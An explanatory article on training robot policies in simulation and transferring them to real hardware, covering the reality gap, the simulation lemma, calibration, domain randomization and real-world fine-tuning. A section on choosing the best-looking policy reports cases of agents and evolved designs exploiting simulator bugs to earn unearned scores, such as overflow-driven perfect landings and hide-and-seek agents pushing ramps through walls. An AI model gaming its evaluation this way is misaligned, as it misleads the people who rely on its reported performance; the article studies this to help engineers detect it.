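Privileged state is information that is available in the simulator but not on the robot, such as an object's mass, its friction and the force at each fingertip. About half of the methods in Abuelsamen's survey train a policy on privileged state in simulation. That policy cannot run on the robot, so 23 of the 113 methods train a second policy to imitate the first using only camera images and joint readings.

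The robot can carry out a finished policy without the reward, but to keep learning in the real world it needs a reward that can be measured there. In *RL Token*, a person judged whether each attempt had succeeded.

### Why walking is easier to simulate than folding

A walking robot makes a few brief contacts with ground that is far heavier than itself. Abuelsamen describes tests by Quentin Le Lidec and colleagues in which the choice of contact method hardly affected the speed of a simulated four-legged robot on flat ground. Some methods gave different results only when the ground was rough and slippery. The policy also receives the robot's state 50 times a second, so it can correct a small error in one step during the next.

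A drone in flight normally touches nothing, so once engineers have weighed it and measured the thrust of its propellers, a few equations can describe most of its motion. Aljalbout and colleagues cite racing drones that learned in simulation and beat human champions. Turbulence is still difficult to simulate, because a slight difference in the air at the start can lead to a completely different flow.

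A hand holds an object through many contacts at once, each close to slipping, and the object is often much lighter than the fingers. Under these conditions, some physics engines produce forces that jam the object in place and disappear once it slides. The developers of MuJoCo closed a simulated hand around a capsule and looked for the longest time step at which the hand kept its grip. Across four engines, this time step ranged from milliseconds to tens of microseconds, a factor of 500. MuJoCo did best, but its developers had designed the test, and they acknowledged that tuning might help the other engines.

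Soft objects can move in far more ways than rigid ones. Six numbers give the position and orientation of a rigid cube, while a shirt modelled as a grid of 100 by 100 points needs 30,000 coordinates. Isaac Lab can simulate cloth and other soft bodies, but the designer still has to find out how easily the fabric stretches, bends and slides over itself, which may differ between a worn shirt and a new one.

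Touch sensors are hard to simulate for a related reason. Many have a soft skin, and their signal depends on how that skin deforms. A physics engine that treats bodies as rigid does not compute this deformation. Taxim, a touch-sensor simulator, reproduces the sensors' images well when an object presses slowly into the skin, but it does not model slipping, which is what a robot hand most needs to detect. In Abuelsamen's survey, 63 of the 113 papers mention touch, but only eight describe a policy that used touch sensors on a real hand.

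Developers have no equations of motion for human behavior to start from. Aljalbout and colleagues write that simulators usually represent people as simple agents with fixed patterns of movement and basic reactions to the robot. If simulated pedestrians always step aside, a delivery robot can learn to drive straight at them. A simulator for the HeartSteps app would need a formula for how quickly people tire of suggestions to walk, which the developers would have to get from a trial with real people.

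## How a simulator's errors enter the learned rule

Suppose an engineer builds a simulator of the site with the ledge and the detour and sets the chance of a fall at 2% instead of the true 5%. In the simulator, the ledge is worth 10 − 110 × 0.02, or 7.8, and the detour is worth 6, so a robot that trains there learns to take the ledge. On the real site it earns 4.5 per trip on average, which is 3.3 less than the simulator predicted and 1.5 less than the robot would have earned on the detour.

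An error in the simulator reduces reward only when it changes what the policy does, so a larger error can do less damage. If the engineer had set the risk at 10%, the ledge would have been worth −1 in the simulator, which is 5.5 too low, but the robot would have learned to take the detour and lost no reward.

### The reality gap and the performance gap

Aljalbout and colleagues define the reality gap as a difference between two environments, whatever policy an engineer later trains. They write the part that concerns motion as

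G_dyn = E[ D( T_sim(· | s, a), T_real(· | s, a) ) ].

Here T(· | s, a) is the probability distribution of the next state after action *a* in state *s*, and D is any measure of how much two distributions differ. E is the average over the states and actions that come up in the real world. A similar formula for perception compares the sensor readings that the simulator and the world produce in the same state. The performance gap belongs to a single policy π:

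G_perf = | J_sim(π) − J_real(π) |,

where J is the policy's expected return.

A common choice for D is the total variation distance, the largest difference in any event's probability under two distributions. It is 0.05 − 0.02 = 0.03 for a step onto the ledge and 0 for the detour. The dynamics gap is an average over real experience, so a robot that never leaves the detour would measure a gap of zero, however wrong the simulator is about the ledge. The performance gap is 3.3 for a policy that takes the ledge and 0 for one that takes the detour.

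A robot's owner wants a high real return, and a small gap between simulated and real performance matters because it makes the simulated return a good guide to the real one. Aljalbout and colleagues describe the goal of transfer from simulation as making this gap as small as possible. Taken literally, this is a poor goal, because a robot that stands still earns nothing in either environment and so has no gap. They also point out that a policy can transfer well from an inaccurate simulator if the policy is robust to the differences.

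They sort the sources of the reality gap into four groups. The table gives one example and one symptom for each.

| Source | A common simplification | Symptom on the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamics | Friction and mass are fixed guesses | Movements overshoot the target or stop short |
| Perception | Sensor noise has a constant size, while a real depth camera's noise varies with distance and surface | The policy fails when the noise changes with the scene |
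| Actuation | Motors deliver the commanded torque instantly | Fast movements are late, jerky or unstable |
| System design | Messages between the robot's computers always arrive on time | The robot slows down or freezes when a message is late |

Some differences between a simulator and a real robot are hard to find. For example, the controller inside a motor may filter or limit the commands it receives, but manufacturers often restrict access to it. Starting conditions can also differ. A simulator can start every attempt with an object at an exact position and speed that no person could reproduce, so the policy may train on situations that seldom occur on the real robot.

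A small omission can spoil a good policy. Say a robot has drifted 1 cm to one side, and at each step the policy commands a movement back by a fraction *k* of the offset it measures. In a simulator whose motors respond at once, the best choice is *k* = 1, which removes the offset in one step. If the real motors respond one step late, the offset *x* follows

x(t + 1) = x(t) − k x(t − 1).

With *k* = 1, the real offset runs 1, 1, 0, −1, −1, 0, 1, 1 and keeps repeating. At 50 steps a second, the robot sways about eight times a second. With *k* = 0.5, which corrects the offset more slowly in the simulator, the real offset runs 1, 1, 0.5, 0, −0.25, −0.25, −0.125 and shrinks toward zero. The training worked correctly in both cases, since *k* = 1 is the best choice for motors without a delay.

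### How far a value can be off

The simulation lemma bounds the performance gap in terms of the reality gap. Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh published it in 2002, in work on exploration. It assumes that the simulator's rewards are correct and lie between 0 and R, and that for every state and action, the simulator's next-state distribution is within total variation distance δ of the real one.

Take any fixed policy. Let P(s′|s) be the real probability of moving from *s* to *s′* under that policy, and P̂(s′|s) the simulated one. The real value V and the simulated value V̂ satisfy

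V(s) = r(s) + γ Σ P(s′|s) V(s′),

V̂(s) = r(s) + γ Σ P̂(s′|s) V̂(s′).

Subtracting one line from the other cancels the rewards. Adding and subtracting γ Σ P̂(s′|s) V(s′) then splits the difference into two sums:

V(s) − V̂(s) = γ Σ [P(s′|s) − P̂(s′|s)] V(s′) + γ Σ P̂(s′|s) [V(s′) − V̂(s′)].

The sum containing P − P̂ is the effect of one wrong step. The simulator has put at most δ of the probability in the wrong place, and values lie between 0 and R/(1 − γ), so this sum is at most δR/(1 − γ). The other sum is an average of the value errors in the next states, so it cannot exceed the largest value error in any state. Calling that largest error Δ gives

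Δ ≤ γδR/(1 − γ) + γΔ, and therefore Δ ≤ γδR/(1 − γ)².

The factor 1/(1 − γ) appears twice, once because the simulator can be wrong at every step and once because a single wrong step can eliminate all the reward that would have followed.

With γ = 0.99 and R = 1, no value can exceed 100. The lemma's bound on the error is 9.9 if δ is 0.001 and 99 if δ is 0.01, and the second bound rules out almost no errors. Errors in the rewards matter much less. The version of the lemma in *Soft Deterministic Policy Gradient with Gaussian Smoothing* (2026) adds ε/(1 − γ) for a reward error of up to ε per step, so an error of 0.001 in each reward changes a value by at most 0.1.

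The bound is loose when δ is large, as Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, explain. The usual derivation lets the simulator misplace a new δ of probability at every step, even after it has misplaced all there is. They instead follow the overlap, the share of probability that the real and simulated runs still have in common, which shrinks by a factor of 1 − δ per step at worst. With correct rewards and R = 1, the largest possible error is then

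1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − δ)).

At γ = 0.99, this bound is 9.0 for δ = 0.001 and 49.7 for δ = 0.01, so a simulator with the larger error still gives some information. No general bound can be lower, because Lobel and Parr construct a pair of environments with exactly this difference.

Suppose a robot earns a reward of 1 at every step while it is standing. In reality it has a 1% chance per step of falling and never getting up, but the simulator leaves this out. The simulated value is 100 and the real value is 50.3. If the robot could get up after a fall and lose only one step's reward, the real value would be 99.0. The same δ of 0.01 lowers the value by about 50 points in the first case and 1 point in the second. The lemma has to allow for the irreversible fall because δ doesn't measure what happens after an error.

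The lemma also gives a worst-case bound, because δ is the largest error in any state, including states the robot never enters. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) uses a version with the average error over the states the policy visits in the simulator. If the simulated robot stays on the ground floor, a badly modelled staircase adds nothing to this bound. But the average can rise during training if the simulated rewards are high where the model is poor.

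Total variation can overstate how much a simulator's errors matter for moving machines. If a real foot always lands exactly 1 mm from the simulated one, the two distributions do not overlap, so δ is 1 and the bound is uninformative, even though a millimetre may make no difference to a walking robot. Lobel and Parr mention related work by Kavosh Asadi and colleagues on smooth transitions, where nearby states lead to nearby results.

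When a robot uses the policy that scored best in the simulator, its loss is the gap in real value between that policy and the one that is actually best. If every simulated value is within ε of the real one, the loss is at most 2ε, because the simulator can underrate the best policy by up to ε and overrate another by up to ε. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) adds that the choice is certain to be right if the best option leads by more than 2ε. At the fork, the detour leads by 1.5, so a simulator whose error is less than 0.75 on each route always produces the right rule. For the ledge, that means estimating the fall risk to within about 0.7 percentage points.

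### Errors that build up

In a long rollout, each simulated step starts from the result of the one before it, so errors accumulate. If the one-step error is at most δ, the real and simulated distributions of states after H steps differ by at most Hδ, up to a maximum of 1, which is a complete mismatch. With δ = 0.001, this bound is 10% after 100 steps and 100% after 1,000. Lobel and Parr's calculation lowers these bounds to 9.5% and 63%.

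Physical errors can also grow over time. If a simulated robot moves 1 cm per second too fast, it is 10 cm out of place after ten seconds. If its acceleration is wrong by 1 cm per second squared, its position is off by 50 cm in the same time. The problem is worse for a balancing robot, because a small tilt causes a bigger one. An error that grows by 10% per step turns 1 mm into 12 cm in 50 steps, which is one second for a policy that acts 50 times a second.

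A simulator may be useless for predicting where a robot will stand a minute from now but still good enough to train a walking policy, because the policy keeps correcting the robot's steps. The simulator's errors do more harm when the policy cannot observe the deviations they cause, or when its corrections depend on something the simulator models incorrectly, such as the delay in the motors.

### Choosing the policy that looks best

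Model exploitation can happen without deliberate cheating, because picking the policy with the highest simulated score is enough to cause it. Say an engineer trains 100 policies that are equally good in reality, and the simulator's error in scoring each one is an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean zero. If the engineer keeps the policy with the highest simulated score, that is the policy with the most positive error.

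The chance that all 100 errors lie below *x* standard deviations is Φ(x)¹⁰⁰, where Φ(x) is the chance that a single error does. The largest error therefore has a median of 2.46 standard deviations and a mean of 2.51. If every policy really succeeds 80% of the time and the errors have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, the policy that scores best in simulation appears to succeed about 92.5% of the time. With ten policies, the best score would be too high by about 1.5 standard deviations, and with a million, by about 4.9.

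Choosing the policy with the highest simulator score still helps when the policies differ in true success rate. If their true rates average 60% with a standard deviation of 5 points, and the simulator's errors have the same spread, the top scorer of 100 policies gets about 78% in the simulator and 69% in reality. It is better than most of the others, but half of its apparent lead over the average comes from the simulator's errors.

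Q-learning overestimates values in the same way, by taking a maximum over noisy estimates. More samples reduce that noise, but a simulator's error is the same in every rollout, so more rollouts do not reduce it. Training also searches far more thoroughly than choosing among 100 policies does, because each update moves the policy towards a higher simulated return, whether the increase comes from a real improvement or from an error in the simulator.

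Evolutionary algorithms, which repeatedly copy the best-scoring designs with random changes, have produced many designs that exploit a simulator's errors. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes swimming creatures that Karl Sims evolved in a simulator with a simple integration method. The method was accurate enough for ordinary movements, but errors built up in fast ones. The creatures evolved to twitch small body parts very quickly, which gave them energy that real physics would not have given them and let them swim unrealistically fast.

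In a later project by Nick Cheney and colleagues, the simulator used longer time steps for creatures with fewer cells, to save computation. Evolution produced creatures with only a few cells, and their lowest cells sank into the ground between time steps. The physics engine pushed these cells back up, which made the creatures vibrate and drift quickly across the floor. The researchers stopped this by raising the minimum body size, increasing the damping at the ground and changing how the simulator calculated the time step.

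In one case from the collection, Robert Feldt evolved a controller in 1997 to brake aircraft landing on a carrier. Near-perfect solutions appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers. They applied a force too large for the computer to store, so the stored value rolled over to zero. The program then calculated no stress on the aircraft or the pilot and gave a perfect score. On a real carrier, the same controller could have torn the aircraft apart.

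Reinforcement learning agents can also learn to exploit a simulator's errors. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes two teams of agents that learned hide-and-seek in the MuJoCo physics engine. The seekers learned to climb onto a box and "surf" on it to the hiders' shelter, which was possible because the simulation let an agent apply a force to itself even when it was not touching the ground. The hiders learned to remove ramps from play by pushing them into a corner at an angle that forced the ramps through the wall.

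Simulators learned from data also have errors, which an agent can learn to exploit. In 2018 David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained an agent to avoid fireballs entirely inside a learned model of the video game Doom. In some early runs, the agent moved in a way that kept the monsters from ever shooting, and it could even make fireballs disappear as they formed. Moving this way has no such effect in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber noted that a policy of this kind usually fails in the real game because it reaches states far from the training data, where the model is wrong.

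Such collections are good evidence that exploitation happens with many methods and in many kinds of simulator, but they are a poor guide to how often it happens, since Lehman and colleagues chose their 32 stories from 90 submissions for being surprising. The visible cases may also be the least dangerous, because anyone who sees a creature vibrate across the floor can tell that something is wrong. A walking policy that relies on slightly too much friction in the simulator looks normal, so the error can go unnoticed until the robot slips.

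Training on real hardware doesn't fully prevent the problem either, because a policy can adapt to the peculiarities of a laboratory as well as to those of a simulator. Dharna and colleagues describe a 2002 experiment in which Jon Bird and Paul Layzell evolved a physical circuit that was supposed to generate a steady signal. The best circuit instead worked as a radio, using the circuit board's tracks as an antenna to pick up signals from nearby computers. It would have been useless in a room without those computers.

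### Replaying real actions

The cheapest way to check a simulator is to use a log of a real run. The engineer starts the simulator in the recorded starting state, feeds in the recorded actions and compares the resulting states. Aljalbout and colleagues call the result the offline replay error:

E_replay = (1/T) Σ ‖s_sim(t) − s_real(t)‖²,

where T is the number of steps. This needs no new trials, and a high error is a strong sign of a large reality gap.

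A low error is less reassuring, because it covers only the actions in the log. A flaw that looks small in the replay can also be serious in use. For a robot moving at half a metre per second, a motor delay of one step shifts the recorded path by only 1 cm but makes the policy with *k* = 1 sway forever. The replay does not reveal the swaying because its actions come from the log and do not respond to the simulated state. A long replay can also exaggerate a flaw, because small errors that a policy would have corrected build up. Restarting the simulator from the recorded state at each step measures the errors before they accumulate.

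Replay works poorly for chance events. Even a perfect simulator may show a safe crossing where the real robot happened to fall, so the engineer has to compare frequencies. If the true risk is 5%, the engineer needs about 210 real crossings, with ten or eleven falls, to show at two standard errors that the risk is not the simulator's 2%. Showing that the ledge is the worse route takes 1,020 crossings, about five times as many, because 5% is closer to the break-even 3.6% than to 2%. Checking a simulator can therefore take far fewer real crossings than learning the rule from real trials alone, at least when the simulator is badly wrong.

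### Comparing scores in simulation and reality

If the purpose of the simulator is to choose between policies, the engineer can test directly whether it ranks them correctly. Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019), in *Sim2Real Predictivity*, scanned a laboratory in 3D, rebuilt it in a simulator called Habitat and ran nine navigation models in both places. A small wheeled robot had to drive around obstacles and stop within 20 cm of a goal. For each model, let *x* be the score in simulation and *y* the score on the robot. The correlation between them is

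r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √( Σ(x − x̄)² Σ(y − ȳ)² ),

where x̄ and ȳ are the averages. It is 1 if the points lie on a rising straight line and near 0 if the simulated score is no guide to the real one.

With the simulator settings from a 2019 competition, the correlation between success rates in simulation and in reality was 0.18. Much of the mismatch arose because a simulated robot that hit a wall slid along it, while the real robot stopped. Models trained in the simulator had learned to use this sliding to cut corners, sometimes through places where no robot could drive. After the researchers tuned the simulator, the correlation rose to 0.844. On a score that also takes path length into account, the number of model pairs ranked differently in simulation and reality fell from 9 to 5, out of 36.

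The sliding is convincing evidence because its cause is clear and the real robot plainly could not do it. The exact correlations are less certain. With only nine models, the 95% range is about 0.41 to 0.97 for the correlation of 0.844, and −0.55 to 0.75 for the correlation of 0.18. Kadian and colleagues also chose the new settings for their high correlation, which may have inflated it a little, just as choosing a policy for its high score inflates that score.

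How well scores in simulation predict scores on real robots depends heavily on how closely the simulation matches the real task. *What do we learn from a large-scale study of pre-trained visual representations* (2023) compares pre-trained vision networks in simulation and on real robots that learned from real demonstrations. Scores on a general simulated benchmark had a correlation of −0.475 with the real scores, so using that benchmark to choose a network would have been worse than picking one at random. In simulations built to mirror the real set-up, the correlation was 0.895.

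*MolmoSpaces* (2026), a more recent benchmark that does not copy one particular laboratory, reports a correlation of 0.96 between its simulated results for picking up objects and results from 752 real picking tasks. The correlations for opening and closing things were also positive, but there were fewer real attempts and the error bars were larger. Simulation can therefore rank policies well on some tasks, but these correlations apply only to the policies compared. A policy that trains for a long time in the same simulator may learn to exploit a flaw that none of the others used, and its simulated score would then be misleading even if the earlier correlation was high.

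*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) points out that the ordinary correlation can be unstable when all the policies perform about equally well in reality. Small random differences then determine most of the result. Spearman's correlation uses only the order of the scores, which is closer to what matters for choosing a policy. The mean maximum rank violation also weights each ranking mistake by the difference in real performance, so swapping policies with success rates of 90% and 40% counts far more than swapping policies with 90% and 89%.

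None of these correlations can detect a constant error. If a simulator overestimates every policy's success rate by 20 points, the correlation is still 1. An engineer can use that simulator to choose between policies, but also needs to know whether the best one is good enough for the real robot.

### Test trials on the real system

For that, the robot has to do the task. If a policy fails with probability *f* and the trials are independent, the chance of no failures in *n* trials is (1 − f)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that is still compatible with a clean record, at 95% confidence, is the one for which this chance is 5%:

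(1 − f)ⁿ = 0.05, so f ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

A robot that completes 30 trials without a failure could still fail 10% of the time. Showing that its failure rate is below 1% takes about 300 trials without a failure, and showing that the rate is ten times lower again takes ten times as many.

Bad policies are much quicker to expose. On the ledge, where the risk is 5%, the first fall takes 20 crossings on average, and there is a 95% chance of at least one fall in the first 59. If the simulator had predicted a risk of one in a million, a single early fall would discredit it. One fall is weaker evidence against a prediction of 2%, so correcting the engineer's figure takes hundreds of crossings.

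The rule of 3/n also fails if testers choose a policy using the same trials they use to estimate its failure rate. If ten policies each have a 5% failure rate and each makes 59 test runs, the chance that at least one has a perfect record is about 40%. The rule would put that policy's failure rate at no more than 5%, with 95% confidence. If testers searched through enough policies, a much worse one could get the same result. The chosen policy needs a new set of trials under the conditions of real use.

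### When more detail doesn't help

In *Reticulating Splines*, a post about one of his lectures, the computer scientist Benjamin Recht (2026) argues that making a simulator more realistic to reduce these errors does not always give better control, and that nobody knows in general how accurate a simulator needs to be. He cites a paper on autonomous driving in which a simple model of a car did as well as a more accurate one. The simple model was kinematic, which means it described the car's motion without the forces that cause it, and it used a low sampling rate.

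Recht explains that a complicated system can look simple to a controller that can measure and influence only a few things about it. For instance, many complicated electrical circuits behave like plain resistors. A simulator may not need to model tyres in detail if the car steers gently and frequently corrects its course. A single driving paper can't show where this stops being true, and driving on ice would be a harder test.

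Recht also warns of the opposite case, in which two systems behave almost identically until somebody connects them to a controller. The late motors, for example, produce nearly the same path as motors without a delay when given recorded commands, but they never settle with *k* = 1. He concludes that a model has to be accurate in exactly the right places, which are usually impossible to know in advance.

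The same one-step error can lower the total score by 1 point or 50, depending on what follows it, so an engineer who halves the average error may have improved only the parts that did not matter. At the fork, adding wind, shadows and every stone on the path would not change the learned rule if the fall risk stayed at 2%, while a crude simulator with a risk of 10% would produce the right rule. Aljalbout and colleagues report experiments in which a model that was more accurate near high-return behaviour gave better control than one with uniform accuracy.

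Accuracy still matters. Kadian and colleagues found that the way a simulator handles walls mattered a great deal, and it is more realistic for robots to stop at walls than to slide along them. They propose judging a simulator mainly by how well it predicts real results, and adding realism where it improves the prediction. This requires some real trials and finds only the flaws that the tested policies reveal.

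Recht also notes that the right settings are hard to measure because an expensive robot always runs with its safety controller on, so its data reflect the robot and the controller together. Suppose the robot's offset follows x(t + 1) = a x(t) + b u(t), and the controller always sets the command *u* to −0.5 x(t). If the offset halves at each step, the data fit both *a* = 1, *b* = 1 and *a* = 1.5, *b* = 2 equally well. But if a new policy uses the gentler command −0.2 x(t), the offset shrinks by 20% per step with the first pair of values and grows by 10% with the second.

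Small random variations in the commands would distinguish the two cases, so Recht's claim that nobody can identify the parameters of such a system is too strong. Someone would still have to try those variations on the real robot.

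## Correcting a simulator, tolerating its errors, and finishing on the real system

An engineer whose simulator does not match the robot can improve the simulator or train a policy that works despite its faults. Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots*, call improving the simulator cumbersome and often impossible, and warn that training a policy to tolerate errors can make it perform worse. Most projects do some of each. As *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (2021) describes, engineers usually build a simulator close to the real system, calibrate it against measurements, and then vary its settings over a range wide enough to include the real system. Practice on the real robot comes last, when the policy should already make fewer expensive mistakes.

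### Fitting the settings to measurements

System identification means setting a simulator's parameters so that its output matches measurements of the real system. An engineer replays the actions from a real run in the simulator under different settings and keeps the settings whose output is closest to the measurements from that run.

The simulated ledge has one setting, the chance of a fall. Suppose the robot makes 200 real crossings and falls ten times, which takes about 12 hours at the earlier rates. The engineer raises the simulated risk from 2% to 5%, and a robot trained in the simulator now learns to take the detour. But the 95% interval for the real risk runs from about 2% to 8%, which includes the break-even risk of 3.6%. Over that interval, the ledge could be worth anything from 7.8 down to 1.2. If the true risk is 5%, about one in five sets of 200 crossings will contain seven falls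 or fewer. The engineer would then enter a risk of 3.5% or less, and the robot would learn to take the ledge.

At this fork the simulator adds nothing, because the 200 crossings already give an average score of 4.5. Calibration helps when one measurement applies to many situations. For example, if a simulator uses the grip of the robot's feet and the shape of the ground to predict falls, measuring the grip on one ledge improves its predictions for 40 other ledges of the same stone.

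Sometimes no choice of settings can make a simulator match the real system. *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI trained a five-fingered robot hand to turn the faces of a Rubik's cube. When the team sent the same commands to the real hand and to its MuJoCo model, with the fingers moving freely, the joints ended up in visibly different positions. In each real finger except the thumb, the last two joints move together and the one nearer the palm bends first, but in the model both joints moved about equally far. The team added a tendon and pulleys to each of these simulated fingers and then fitted the settings to the recorded positions, which improved performance significantly. Because the fingers touched nothing during this calibration, it could not check the contact forces involved in gripping a cube.

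### Learning what the equations leave out

The motors of ANYmal, the four-legged robot that Rudin and colleagues later trained, have their own controllers and delays as well as springs. An earlier set of equations for these motors had nearly 100 parameters. Hwangbo and colleagues spent more than a week tuning a model of this kind, which included the control code that runs on the real motors. Neither a policy trained with this model nor one trained with ideal motors, which deliver any torque instantly, could take a single step on the real robot without falling. In both cases the limbs shook violently, probably because the models did not account properly for delays. The drifting robot with *k* = 1 is a simpler example of the same fault.

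The researchers replaced the motor equations with a small neural network. To collect data, they made the real robot move its feet in waves of 5 to 10 cm, at 1 to 25 cycles a second, and pushed it by hand. Because all 12 joints use the same motor, less than four minutes of recording at 400 measurements a second gave more than a million examples. The network took a joint's speed and its distance from the target angle, at the present moment and 0.01 and 0.02 seconds earlier, and predicted the torque. On data held back from training, its average error was 0.74 newton metres, compared with 3.55 for the ideal motor, while the real motors can produce up to 40.

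A policy trained in the simulator with this network drove the real ANYmal at 1.5 metres per second, compared with 1.58 in simulation. This was 25% faster than the robot's previous record. Another policy got the robot up after a fall from all nine starting poses tested. The policies kept working for more than three months, even though configuration changes added about 2 kg to the robot and a new drive had a spring three times as stiff.

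The learned motor model was most accurate for movements like those in the recordings it was trained on, and its error rose by 30% on movements made by the finished policies. When the recordings covered too narrow a range of frequencies, the simulated robot developed unnatural oscillations during training.

A residual model keeps the existing equations and learns only their error:

next state = f(s, a) + g(s, a),

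where *f* is the simulator's prediction and *g* is a correction learned from the differences between predicted and measured results. If the equations are nearly right, the correction is small and simple, and a short recording may be enough to learn it.

In *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*, Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2023) needed about 50 seconds of real flight to correct their simulator. Their drone system, Swift, races with only its onboard camera and motion sensors. A first policy trained in simulation for 50 minutes, then flew the real track three times while external cameras measured the drone's exact position. The researchers used these flights to calculate how far the real accelerations differed from the simulated ones. For each new state, a residual model corrects the simulated acceleration by the average difference at the five most similar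 recorded moments.

The researchers built a second correction for the drone's estimate of its own position, which drifts when fast motion blurs the camera image. The drift looked random, so they generated a different plausible drift for each simulated flight. The policy then trained in the corrected simulator for another 20 million steps, a fifth as many as in its original training.

Swift raced three human champions, each of whom had practised on the track for a week. It won 15 of 25 races: five of nine against Alex Vanover, four of seven against Thomas Bitmatta and six of nine against Marvin Schaepper. It also set the fastest time, half a second ahead of the best human. Eight of its ten losses involved a collision with a gate or the other drone. The results show that a policy trained in simulation, with less than a minute of real flight to correct the simulator, could race at the level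 of champions on that track. They do not prove that Swift was better, because a racer only as good as its opponents would win at least 15 of 25 races about one time in five.

The contribution of the corrections is less clear. In simulated tests with realistic noise or air resistance, Swift finished but several rival methods failed to complete a lap. Kaufmann and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison was not entirely fair, because only Swift had used real data. They then gave the rivals the same model of position errors, and Swift was still the only one to complete the track reliably. But the tests favoured Swift, because their errors came from the model it had trained on.

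The corrections are also specific to one track and one set of conditions. Swift's vision can fail when the lighting changes, and unlike human pilots, Swift never learned to continue after a crash. A second round of real flights and retraining barely changed its performance, so repeating the procedure on the same track would not remove these limits.

### Training across many simulators

Some errors remain because nobody has measured them. Domain randomization draws new settings for each simulated run and trains one policy to maximize the average return,

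E[ J(π; ξ) ],

where J(π; ξ) is the return of policy π in a simulator with settings ξ (xi), and the average is over the range of settings that the designer chose.

In *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017) trained a network to locate objects in simulated images with random, unrealistic textures. With no training on real images, it located real objects to within about 1.5 cm, accurate enough for a robot to pick them out of clutter. If simulated images vary enough, the network can process a real one as another variation. An object's colour doesn't affect its position, so the network loses little by ignoring colour.

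In 2018 Xue Bin Peng and colleagues randomized a simulator's physics, including masses and friction, and transferred the resulting policy to a real arm that pushed a puck. Unlike colour, these physical properties can change which action is best. A policy that has to work across all the randomized settings may therefore do worse in each one than a policy trained only for that setting.

Suppose the engineer draws the ledge's fall risk uniformly from 0 to 10% for each simulated trip through the fork. The average risk is 5%, so the ledge is worth 4.5 on average and the robot learns to take the detour. The detour is the right choice if the real risk is 5%. If the real risk is 1%, the ledge is worth 8.9, and the robot gets 2.9 less per trip on average than it would by taking the ledge.

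The range of risks used in simulation can change which route the robot learns to take. With risks from 0 to 7%, the ledge averages 6.15 and the robot takes it. With risks from 0 to 8%, the ledge averages 5.6 and the robot takes the detour. The engineer cannot find the right range by training longer in simulation, but can narrow it with real measurements. With the range of 2% to 8% found in the 200 crossings, the robot still takes the detour, and the most it can give up by avoiding the ledge is 1.8 per trip, compared with 4 for a range of 0 to 10%.

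Tolerance is a better trade-off for the robot that drifts to one side. Suppose half the simulated robots have motors that respond at once, the other half have motors that respond one step late, and training minimizes the sum of the squared offsets. The best single value of *k* is about 0.55. If the real motors respond at once, this value makes the sum about 25% larger than it would be with *k* = 1. If they respond one step late, the offset dies away, whereas with *k* = 1 the robot would sway forever.

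Hwangbo and colleagues combined both approaches in their simulator. They used a learned model to correct the simulated motors, whose errors had made the robot fall, and randomized the robot's body. Their design files left out cables and electronics, so they expected errors of up to about 20% in the robot's inertial properties. They trained on 30 versions of ANYmal, varying the mass of each part by up to 15% and its centre of mass by up to 2 cm. Kaufmann and colleagues trained Swift without randomizing the drone's physics, relying instead on corrections from real flights. A racing drone flies close to its limits, so allowing for a heavier or weaker drone would probably slow it down.

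Setting dozens of ranges by hand is laborious. Automatic domain randomization, the method OpenAI used for its robot hand, starts from a single calibrated simulator. From time to time, the program tests the policy with one setting at the edge of its current range. It widens the range if the policy does well and narrows it if the policy does badly, so training gets harder as the policy improves. But the program measures how much variation the policy can handle in simulation, and a wide range for friction doesn't help with an error in something the simulator never varies.

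A conventional solving program chose which faces of the cube to turn, so the policy only had to learn the finger movements. OpenAI estimated the hand's total practice at roughly 13,000 simulated years. The best policy then made ten attempts on the real hand, using a cube with built-in sensors that reported the angles of its faces. It solved a maximally difficult scramble in two attempts and got at least halfway in six. With so few attempts, the 95% interval for the 20% success rate runs from about 3% to 56%. Although all of the learning took place in simulation, some parts of the real hand broke over time, and it needed stronger ones.

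### Policies that adjust while they act

A policy that receives only the present state must respond the same way in every simulator where that state occurs, but a policy with memory can also use recent events. If the drifting robot commands a correction and its offset does not change on the next step, its motors are responding late, and the policy can use a *k* of about 0.47, the best value for that delay. If the offset changes at once, the policy can use a *k* of 1.

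A recurrent network can provide this memory because it carries information from each step to the next. Randomized training rewards the network for storing whatever helps it choose later actions, such as signs of a heavy object or a slow joint. On the real robot, the weights stay fixed and only the contents of the memory change. Akkaya and colleagues found clear signs of this adaptation in the hand's policy. When they erased the memory partway through simulated attempts, the policy's next moves were slower, but it then regained its speed.

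Another design separates control from estimation. In 2021 work on four-legged robots, Ashish Kumar and colleagues first trained a policy that received a compressed description of the simulator's true settings, such as friction and the robot's load. They then trained a second network to estimate that description from the robot's recent movements. The real robot has no direct access to the true settings, so the policy uses the estimate instead.

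Both designs depend on evidence that arrives quickly and does little harm. Suppose a robot at the fork starts with the range of 0 to 10% and records how its crossings end. It would need 17 safe crossings in a row before its average estimate of the risk fell below 3.6%. If the true risk is 5%, the robot has a 42% chance of completing such a run and wrongly switching to the ledge. Small slips that do not end in a fall are more frequent and do less damage, so they would make a better signal, but the robot could use them only if the simulator correctly related slips to falls.

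Adaptation can also fail because the real system is unlike anything included in training. Wagenmaker, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming the Sim-to-Real Gap*, study simulators that do not match the real system at any setting. They consider randomization and adaptation unlikely to work there, so the remaining correction has to come from experience on the real system.

### Real practice after simulated practice

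Fine-tuning continues a policy's training on the real robot. A simulator can supply the starting policy, stored experience, a way to score attempts, and a list of situations that need practice.

*TwinRL* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows how real practice can stall. A VLA trained on 30 demonstrations of inserting a block in one part of a robot's workspace never succeeded when tested in another part. About two hours of trial and error did not solve the problem, because the robot earned rewards too inconsistently to learn from them. Adding 30 simulated demonstrations from the unfamiliar part before any practice instead raised the success rate there to 62.5%.

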